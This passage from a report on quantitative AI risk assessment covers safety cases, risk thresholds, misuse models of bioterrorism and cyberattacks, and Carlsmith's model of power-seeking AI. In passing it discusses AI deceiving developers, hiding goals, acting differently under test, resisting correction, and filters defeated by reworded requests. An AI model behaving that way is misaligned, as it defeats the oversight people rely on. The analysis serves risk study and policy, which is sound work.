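Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the four stages to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak its code. He found causes that he thinks a less structured analysis could miss. AI developers' safety policies describe mostly unstructured methods, such as workshops and discussions with experts. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of Google's services. Google judged that an analysis done in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the time spent, although a dangerous defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

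STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so an assessor can use it to fill in the first column of Kaplan and Garrick's list but needs another method to estimate the probabilities in the second.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, among other things. In 2024, several groups of researchers proposed that AI developers write them too.

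Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. The argument might depend on four sub-claims: the developer has identified the steps where attackers most need help, its filters block questions about those steps, users can't get around the filters, and nobody can steal the model and run it without them. If the developer is 95 percent confident in each sub-claim and the doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole argument should be 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. If the doubts are linked in some unknown way, it could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent. With 20 sub-claims, it would be 36 percent if the doubts were independent, and possibly much lower if they weren't.

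A second argument can restore some confidence if it rests on different grounds, as it did for the Large Hadron Collider. But two arguments about the same AI model often rely on the same tests, and a model that recognised those tests could undermine both.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed arguments can be used to estimate the risk that a safety case is wrong. It multiplies the chance of an error in the case by the chance of a disaster given that error, so 81 percent confidence in the case doesn't imply a 19 percent chance of disaster. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance when the case is wrong, the possibility of error adds about 1 in 5,000 to the yearly risk. The 1 in 1,000 figure is at least as hard to estimate as the 81 percent.

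Confidence in a safety case should also fall over time, because users find new ways around filters and the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools. If there is a 3 percent chance each month that one of the sub-claims stops being true without anyone noticing, confidence will drop from 81 to about 57 percent in a year. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that developers repeat a risk assessment after a major update, after someone discovers a new kind of attack, and at regular intervals. The same schedule would make sense for safety cases.

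Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they see three ways such work on AI could go wrong. Developers could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public. Bloomfield and Rushby found the international discussion in 2024 too focused on malicious users with extremely capable future systems. Mediocre AI can also do harm without malice, for instance by spreading poor information or doing people's jobs badly.

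Bloomfield and Rushby also think that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. American regulators certify aircraft software only as part of a whole aircraft, because whether software is dangerous depends on what it controls. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to run a chemical plant. They conclude that the customer has to do much of the hazard analysis, but the developer can help by making claims about the model that customers can use in their own analysis.

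Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and concluded that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage people to look for dangers. An AI developer with a release date has a similar incentive to look for evidence that its system is safe. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a developer can make this easier by defining the system's use more narrowly than customers will really use it. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues want developers to base safety cases on risk models that start from possible harms, and not to substitute a safety case for such a model.

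### Four assumptions that may not hold

PRA works for reactors partly because analysts can list most kinds of failure in advance. They can't do this for a language model, but they can list many of the worst outcomes. A deadly epidemic or a long power cut has a limited number of immediate causes, whatever part an AI system played in them. An analysis that works backwards from the outcome is therefore more likely to be complete than one that works forwards from everything the system can do. Neither approach helps with outcomes that nobody has thought of.

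Analysts also assume that the parts stay much the same and that they know how the parts' failures are linked. A new version of a language model can change many probabilities at once. If an attack has three steps that each succeed 20 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds in 0.8 percent of attempts. A better model that raises each step to 30 percent more than triples the total, to 2.7 percent. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be linked, and one with 10 inputs has 45. Most current AI risk models treat the inputs as independent, which they consider rarely justified.

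More failure data will come with time, but some failures may stay hidden. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre in the boot. If a test catches a model deceiving its users and the developer trains the model to pass that test, the model may become honest, or it may become better at avoiding detection. In the second case, the recorded failure rate falls while the danger stays the same or grows. Refineries test rarely used valves to find hidden failures, but an AI model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it is being tested.

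Finally, PRA treats failures as matters of chance. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000. For ordinary users, this rate might predict how often the filter will fail. An attacker who tries 3,000 differently worded requests has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse and share it. A second filter with the same miss rate would cut random failures to one in a million if the two were independent, but an attacker can keep searching for a wording that gets past both. Nuclear regulators handle sabotage largely outside PRA. They describe an attacking force and require each plant to show that it could defend against that force.

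The four problems don't affect every AI risk equally. PRA should work fairly well for estimating how often a company's AI assistant will accidentally send a customer's records to the wrong person, because the company can count the cases and nobody is trying to cause them. It is much less suited to estimating how often a new model will help a state's spies or deceive its own developer.

### Guarantees for the worst cases

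Touzet and colleagues propose that AI regulators combine fixed requirements with probabilities, as aviation regulators do. Developers would have to guarantee that certain unacceptable events cannot happen, and would estimate probabilities for the remaining risks. Independent experts would check the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance before allowing a system into use.

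Nobody can currently give such a guarantee for a language model. Engineers can show that a conventional program meets its specification because they know what each part is for. A language model has no such design to check, so its developers can't show how it will respond to every possible input. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

Some guarantees are possible without understanding the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simpler programs that check a system's actions as it runs. Nuclear plants have similar protection systems that step in when pressure or temperature leaves a safe range. If an AI agent can make payments only through a guard that rejects any above $10,000, engineers can check the guard thoroughly and ignore how the agent reasons. The guard would also have to add up payments, since the agent could otherwise send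 $9,000 a hundred times.

Guards work best when a simple measurement separates safe actions from dangerous ones. A guard can easily check the size of a payment, but to judge whether an answer about viruses would help a murderer more than a medical student, it would have to consider what the text means and who is asking. Such a guard would probably need to be a language model too, so it would lack guarantees as well. The division Touzet and colleagues propose would therefore be easiest to apply to harmful actions by AI agents and hardest to apply to dangerous knowledge, which is central to the risk of biological attack.

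A family of proposals called "guaranteed safe AI" would go further and prove that a system's actions stay within a formal specification, given a mathematical model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby regard it as an exception to the generally weak methods they found, but think it explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking the requirements, which matter because a proof that software met its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

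### How much risk is too much?

A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity beyond which a developer may not build or release a system. Other industries already use such thresholds. According to the MIRI essay, well-run American oil companies routinely accept, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. Applying the oil companies' limit to AI in strict proportion to the number of deaths would mean tolerating a 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people. Many people would want a stricter limit, because most victims of an AI accident, unlike refinery workers and astronauts, would not have agreed to the risk.

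AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung found risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

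As an invented example, suppose a model is allowed to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Without AI, five groups try each year, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is already about 1 in 10,000. The model can then at most double each group's chance of success without exceeding the limit, and the developer could set its capability threshold at the test score that corresponds to a doubling. If ten groups try instead of five, the model can raise each group's chance by at most 50%. The right capability threshold therefore depends on the number of groups, which no test of the model can measure.

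### What the law requires and what developers publish

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice. Those who sign promise to model and estimate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, using "state of the art" methods. They may express their estimates in words such as "moderate" rather than in numbers.

California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish how they intend to reduce them. The law specifies how severe a catastrophe is but sets no maximum probability for one, and a risk threshold needs both. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing severe harm and to report critical safety incidents. The incident reports could help supply the missing failure data.

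Developers' own risk reports mostly describe risk with words such as "low" rather than frequencies. In 2025, Anthropic's first report on the risk that a model might sabotage people's work called that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The engineer who wrote the MIRI essay knew of no major developer that had published a concrete estimate of residual risk, the risk left after all precautions. In the industries he describes, decision-makers commonly see the risk before precautions, the proposed precautions and the residual risk, so they can tell how much safety their money would buy.

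A rating such as "very low" can conceal large disagreements, because one reader could take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They had all agreed on the wording, but when Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

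A paper from the Hoover Institution objects that verbal ratings often mix facts with preferences. Someone who calls a risk "low" may mean that it is unlikely or that it is worth taking. It adds that such ratings don't let people compare risks rationally or account systematically for the links between them. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. Numbers also let a regulator add risks together, which verbal ratings don't. If 20 developers each create an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of the same kind of catastrophe, the combined yearly risk is about 1 in 500.

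The main argument against numerical thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to apply them. If a best guess of 1 in 100,000 a year is uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, the true risk could be far below a limit of 1 in 10,000 or up to ten times above it. By the rule of three, confirming that limit from experience would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. A binding limit would also give developers a reason to choose favourable assumptions. In a model that multiplies five inputs, halving each one divides the result by 32, and each of the five choices might look reasonable to an outsider.

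These are good reasons not to base permission to release a system on a single number, but they are weaker reasons for publishing no number. The uncertainty is the same when a developer simply rates a risk "low", and readers have no assumptions to dispute. A regulator could start by requiring developers to publish a range for each major risk and the inputs behind it. It could then set binding limits only for risks where independent assessors reach similar estimates. The NRC did something similar in 1979, when it rejected WASH-1400's overall risk figure but let its staff keep using the method to compare reactor designs.

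## Causal models of AI misuse

Few published estimates of AI risk give enough detail for an outsider to redo the calculation. Two estimates of the risk from deliberate misuse largely do. Luca Righetti, of the AI policy non-profit GovAI, modelled epidemics started by people acting alone, and the research group SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Six numbers for an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, wanted to know how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if tests showed that AI helps people make viruses. He multiplies six numbers:

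expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, for instance by avoiding the police.
- R is the chance that such a person tries in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.
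- D is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic.

He estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups: biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience; people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"); and everyone else who could afford to try.

The data are best for A. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplied this by 16 to count earlier graduates whose skills are still useful, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000 people. He rounded this to 100,000, then raised it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

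He found no public experiment on how well novices do this kind of work, so he based L mainly on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey about biological weapons. The median answers implied about 1 percent for science graduates and 11 percent for biologists, but individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. An earlier panel had put highly skilled people at 55 to 75 percent, and he settled on 20 percent for biologists. L also depends on how long people keep trying. He concluded from past terrorist plots and the survey that about half of those still trying give up each time the required effort doubles, and he checked this roughly against data on diets and gym membership. If he is right, AI would have to help people within the first few months to raise L much.

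For O, he used reference classes with very different success rates. Since the Second World War, 2 of 32 plots against American presidents injured the target, while 18 of 23 major heists succeeded. Terrorists obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 45 percent of 581 recorded attempts.

R is the hardest to estimate. Righetti judged that about two past cases per 200 million person-years resembled the attack he had in mind, or 0.01 per million people a year. Plots against presidents are about ten times as common. Some survey answers went as high as 100 per million, but he suspected those respondents had misread the question. He chose 0.3 per million for biologists, with a range from 0.03 to 3.

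E is 20 percent for all three groups. It is roughly the product of three guesses (40, 50 and 80 percent, which multiply to 16 percent), and he withheld much of the reasoning because it is sensitive. D is 2.5 million deaths, an average based on the history of natural epidemics. In most of the sources he compared, the average was between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding the rarest epidemics, those that killed more than 100 million people, lowered it to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

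### Multiplying it out

Righetti then assumed that AI systems had crossed two thresholds and that nobody had added safeguards. AI would cross the first if it led to a 10-percentage-point rise, in a randomised trial, in the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It would cross the second if it helped graduates write attack plans that an expert panel rated satisfactory. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no such rise with the models of mid-2025, although its participants had less training than science graduates and had eight weeks instead of three months.

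In this scenario, L rises from 1 to 11 percent for science graduates. Righetti also doubled L for biologists and raised it tenfold for everyone else. He doubled R for the two less trained groups, since people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. He left O unchanged, assuming that help with planning would roughly offset the lower ability of the newly capable people.

The summary table labels O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite of what Righetti means. In the body of his report, he defines O as the success rate and uses it that way. Taking the label literally would give 2.4 percent for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI, more than twice his published result. This is the calculation with the correct definition:

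| Group | A | L | O | R, per million | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, baseline | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.60% |
| Science graduates, baseline | 20 million | 1% | 33% | 0.03 | 0.20% |
| Everyone else, baseline | 200 million | 0.1% | 33% | 0.01 | 0.07% |
| Biologists, with AI | 150,000 | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Science graduates, with AI | 20 million | 11% | 33% | 0.06 | 4.4% |
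| Everyone else, with AI | 200 million | 1% | 33% | 0.02 | 1.3% |

The baseline chances add up to 0.87 percent. Multiplying by E gives a 0.17 percent yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying that by D gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year. With AI, the same steps give a 1.4 percent yearly chance and 34,000 expected deaths. Righetti's published results are lower: 0.15 percent and 2,000 deaths at baseline, and about 1.0 percent and 14,000 deaths with AI.

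The results differ because he gave each input a range, ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations and reported the median outcome, rather than multiplying these values. Some values in his table are close to the middle of their range, but others are averages. The range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million, so its middle on a logarithmic scale is 1 million, not 2.5 million. Using 1 million would give 1,700 baseline deaths, close to the published figure.

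Medians can't simply be added either. His median yearly chances of an attack are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 percent for the three groups, which sum to 0.5 percent, but the median for all three together is about 1 percent, because the simulated total is high whenever any one group's chance is high. The report also gives inconsistent values of O for the two less trained groups: 33 percent in the summary, 26 percent in later tables and 50 percent in the text. Using 26 percent lowers the multiplied probabilities to 0.16 and 1.1 percent.

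Righetti's "expected deaths" are therefore medians, but a decision should rest on means. If his results roughly follow a lognormal curve, his ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. The mean probabilities would be about 0.35 and 2.6 percent. He values the difference between his medians, 12,000 deaths a year, at about $100 billion a year, but the difference between the means is about 50,000 deaths a year.

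Biologists account for 70 percent of the baseline risk in the table but only 18 percent of the risk with AI. Most of the increase comes from science graduates, because there are so many of them. But the trial in Righetti's threshold would directly measure only one of the changes he makes, the rise in L for science graduates. That change alone raises the chance of an epidemic from 0.17 to 0.57 percent, a third of the total increase. The rest depends on his assumptions about the other groups and how many more people would try.

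### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six experts and five superforecasters read a draft and entered their own numbers. These are the medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
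| Deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had seen his figures first and may have stayed near them. Individual reviewers disagreed with one another much more, and for some inputs one reviewer's range lay entirely above another's. One reviewer didn't believe that AI could solve the technical problems for someone working alone, while another expected it to help more than most people think.

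The group medians aren't always consistent with each other. The six experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but their median estimate of the number of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median comes from a separate question, so different experts may have given the middle answer each time.

Righetti also compared his results with the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey, whose respondents had not seen his estimates. Under the most similar assumptions, the respondents' median estimate rose from 0.3 to about 2 percent. The survey included epidemics caused by accidents, which may explain part of the difference. But Righetti had chosen several of his inputs using answers from the same survey, so the comparison is only a partial check.

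### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published their cyber models in December 2025. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities, and kept nine.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
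3. Estimate every factor without AI, from incident reports, case studies and experts' advice.
4. Choose benchmarks to represent the abilities of an AI system.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as those abilities improve.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a distribution of yearly damage.

Murray and colleagues split the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But a model made of small steps leaves out routes that nobody has written down, which an expert judging the whole attack can allow for. They therefore stopped splitting a step when they thought the split would add more error than it removed.

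They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline numbers. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, they falsified three, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and subtler errors might have passed.

The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, the experts considered about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest an AI system could solve at least nine times in ten, and estimated the factor for criminals using that system. Analysts can interpolate between these estimates to find a value for any benchmark score.

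In the invented hospital example, an attempt gets into the network 10 percent of the time without AI. Suppose experts estimate that this rises to 20 percent with an AI system that can solve only easy tasks, 40 percent with one that can also solve moderate tasks and 60 percent with one that can solve hard ones. The estimate for a system halfway between the last two levels is 50 percent. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05, so 200 attempts a year would lead to ten successes and $30 million of damage.

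Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can get into a network by either of two routes, which succeed independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For example, if the routes succeed 12 and 9 percent of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20 percent.

A single model took the experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight. They found that the AI systems of 2025 added risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a system able to solve every task in the benchmarks would add significantly more. All four factors contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently favour skilled or unskilled attackers. Of the 14 tactics, AI helped most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

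Murray and colleagues published the exact numbers so that experts could identify the inputs they disagree with, not as a basis for decisions. Their caution is justified, especially for the eight models that rely on a language model's estimates.

### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the open problems in this field. They compare SaferAI's method with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. SaferAI also runs its simulations on a Bayesian network, but leaves out many possible links between variables to keep the calculation manageable.

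A network can represent a hidden cause that affects several steps. Suppose again that half of all criminal groups are skilled and get past each of two barriers half the time, while the rest get past each one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a group that has passed the first barrier is skilled is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05), or 83 percent. Its chance of passing the second barrier is therefore 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.43, compared with an average of 0.3 across all groups. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.43 gives the correct chance of passing both, 0.13.

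The same rule lets analysts add evidence as it arrives. In an invented example, a regulator tolerates at most a 10 percent yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. The chance is 5 percent if an AI system has moderate hacking ability and 15 percent if it has high ability. After early tests, the probability of high ability is 40 percent, so the risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percent, just under the limit. A new test then produces a result that is twice as likely if the system has high ability than if it has moderate ability. The probability of high ability rises to 57 percent and the risk to 10.7 percent, so the developer would need more safeguards before release.

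The drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes. With ten causes, it needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues also warn that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for such networks. A full network is probably worth the effort only for a few strong links, such as the effect of an attacker's skill on every step. A simpler model like SaferAI's would do for the rest.

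### When the inputs move together

Ignoring correlations between a model's inputs can make its upper range much too low. Suppose two inputs follow lognormal distributions, and each is uncertain by a factor of ten either way with 90 percent confidence. If they are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 26 either way, and its mean is 7 times its median. If the logarithms of the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of 54, and its mean is 19 times its median. The median is the same in both cases, so reporting only the median would hide the difference.

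Righetti's model shows the same effect when AI makes people both more able and more willing to attack. Raising L alone to 10 percent for science graduates leaves median deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising R alone to 1 per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings median deaths above 100,000 a year. SaferAI's models lack such a link, so they would not account for a similar effect among cybercriminals.

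Estimates can also be too low if they ignore links between successive steps. Someone who succeeds at a difficult task in the laboratory is probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely than average to manage the next steps. Righetti therefore raised his estimate of O above what his evidence suggested for people in general. He also warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an event into many steps, forget to estimate each step's probability as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and get a tiny number when they multiply the probabilities. For example, six steps at 50 percent each give an overall probability of 1.6 percent. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall probability is 26 percent.

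As a safeguard, Righetti showed the reviewers what their inputs implied and then asked them for an overall estimate. Several chose a different number from the implied one. This step may correct for links the model leaves out, but it also lets reviewers return to what they believed before. One reviewer said that the laboratory and practical steps were too intertwined to estimate separately.

### Defenders, missing routes and outgrown tests

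Both models cover a single year, and neither represents how defenders and attackers respond to each other. Righetti deliberately estimated the risk without new safeguards so that decision-makers could judge how much safeguards would help, which means his result is a forecast only if none are added. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Applying that reduction to Righetti's medians would lower the yearly chance from 1.0 percent to about 0.24 percent.

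Murray and colleagues asked their experts to consider which defences would still work against attackers with AI, but not how defenders would use AI. In the hospital example, AI raised attackers' chance of getting into the network to 50 percent and the number of successful attacks to ten a year. If AI also helped staff notice intruders sooner, so that attackers locked the records 20 percent of the time instead of 40, that number would fall to five. The attackers might then switch to hospitals without such tools, which a model of an average hospital wouldn't show.

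Leaving out scenarios lowers the totals. Righetti excludes organised groups, governments and other kinds of weapon, and SaferAI models nine of 560 combinations. SaferAI also assumes that no attack succeeds by an unlisted route. If the two routes into the hospital's network work 12 and 9 percent of the time, the chance of getting in is 20 percent, but an unlisted third route that works 5 percent of the time would raise it to 24 percent. These omissions make the totals lower bounds only if the numbers for the included scenarios are right, because an overestimate of R could easily outweigh everything Righetti left out.

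Adding up SaferAI's nine scenarios would not give the total risk from cyberattacks either, because each scenario is meant to represent a wider category. To compare the results with a regulator's limit, Murray and colleagues would first have to estimate how much of its category each scenario covers. If a scenario with $12 million of yearly damage covers a quarter of the attacks in its category, the whole category causes about $48 million a year, assuming the other attacks are equally harmful.

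Benchmarks cause a different problem. Once an AI system can solve every task, even a much better system would get the same risk estimate. Murray and colleagues therefore use only benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum. But hacking tests have not stayed hard for long. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved AISI's toughest range in every attempt. The human experts also disagreed most about the effects of AI systems that could solve the hardest tasks, so the estimates were already weakest for the most capable systems.

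Analysts can switch to a harder benchmark, but they then need a new mapping. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts' answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on which of two benchmarks described an AI system's ability. This suggests that a language model could produce a new mapping quickly and consistently, though it doesn't show that either mapping is correct.

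### Checking a model that has no outcomes

If Righetti's baseline of 0.15 percent a year is right, there is a 96 percent chance of 30 years without an epidemic of this kind. If the true rate is 1 percent a year, the chance is still 74 percent. If both rates had seemed equally likely at first, we would need about 350 years without such an epidemic for the lower rate to become 20 times as likely as the higher one.

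Cyberattacks happen often enough that models of their damage can be checked fairly quickly against yearly losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the model is probably wrong. This test works for large errors, but a predicted rise of 50 percent would be much harder to confirm, because a few enormous attacks can change the yearly total by more than that, and improved defences could hide a real effect of AI.

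Analysts can also check parts of a model against historical records. For example, applying Righetti's baseline values of R to everyone in the three groups implies about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, most of them by people with almost no chance of success. That would be more than 80 attempts between 1993 and 2024, but he found only 13 recorded cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind in those years. Either most attempts leave no public trace or R is too high for the less trained groups. There is some evidence for the first explanation, since experts told Righetti that attempts involving one poison were over 30 times as common as public records suggest.

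The answer matters much more for the AI scenario than for the baseline. In the multiplied table, dividing R by six for science graduates and for everyone else would lower the baseline chance of an epidemic only from 0.17 to 0.13 percent. It would lower the chance with AI from 1.4 to 0.4 percent, because those two groups account for more than four-fifths of that risk.

### Sensitivity, comparisons and rankings

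Sensitivity analysis shows which input contributes most to the uncertainty. For biologists, Righetti's 90 percent ranges for R and D each span a factor of 100, while those for A and L each span a factor of 10. If all six inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, R and D each contribute 38 percent of the variance in the logarithm of deaths, and L contributes less than 10 percent. Even a laboratory trial that measured L perfectly would hardly narrow the range for total deaths. The trial would be more useful for estimating how much AI adds to that total, because L is one of the few inputs that AI changes in his scenario.

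Another way to handle uncertainty is to compare several models. The median chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold in Righetti's model, sixfold among his reviewers and sevenfold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The added risk differs more, at 0.9, 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. The similar multiples are some reassurance, but less than three independent models would give, because the reviewers worked from Righetti's draft and he worked partly from the survey.

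Ratios are also less sensitive to some errors, because a mistake that affects both scenarios equally cancels out. If the true value of E were 2 percent instead of 20, both of Righetti's totals would be ten times too high, but AI would still multiply the risk by the same amount. Rankings share this advantage, as they do for reactors, and Murray and colleagues suggest using their models to find the steps where extra defences or new benchmarks would help most. But ratios and rankings aren't enough to decide whether a system is safe to release, because that also depends on how large the risk was to begin with. A sevenfold increase may be acceptable if the original risk was negligible, but would not be if the yearly chance of an epidemic was already 1 percent.

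Better estimates of the added risk will require evidence that outsiders don't have. Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation, institutions that keep risk models up to date, and tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. Tiered disclosure would suit E, since Righetti offers to share further details with some decision-makers. For R, he notes that governments may have information about unpublicized plots that were foiled or abandoned. An official who added counts of those plots to his model could probably narrow the range for the total more than another laboratory trial would.

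## Causal models of losing control of AI

Righetti and SaferAI could each estimate a baseline and then how much AI adds to it. There is no baseline for losing control of AI, so a model of it has to estimate the whole risk.

The best-known causal model of losing control of AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from such a loss of control by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction would count, and so might a future in which people survive but machines make all the important decisions.

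His argument rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans ahead would be more likely to achieve its goal with more money, computers or influence, so it would have a reason to seek them even if nobody had told it to. Unlike a leaking reactor, a system whose goal differed from what its developers intended would also have a reason to resist correction.

### Six premises

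Carlsmith considers AI systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand fairly accurately what power over people would let them do.

He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns move all his estimates by 15 percentage points, except that the final estimate can rise only to 100 percent.

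| Premise, by 2070 | Estimate | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
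| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.8% | 18% |

Few people could defend a probability of 65 percent over 50 or 80 percent for any one of these premises, yet using 80 percent for all of them gives a product more than twenty times as large as using 50 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave a range from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

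The two 40 percent figures lower the final probability most. For premise 3, he thought it would be very hard to control a system's goals completely, because developers train systems to do well on something they can measure and don't set the goals directly. But he expected tests to reveal many problems before release, and he wasn't sure how often a system would successfully hide its goals. For premise 5, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the defeat of humanity. Governments might react to the first disaster with bans or new safety rules.

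The product is a lower bound, given these estimates, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but left the six numbers in the text unchanged. Raising the probability of premise 5 from 40 to 80 percent would double the product.

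### Twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Twelve of the reviews are public, including those by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the AI researchers Neel Nanda and Ben Garfinkel, and the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. The numbered columns refer to the premises.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
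|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
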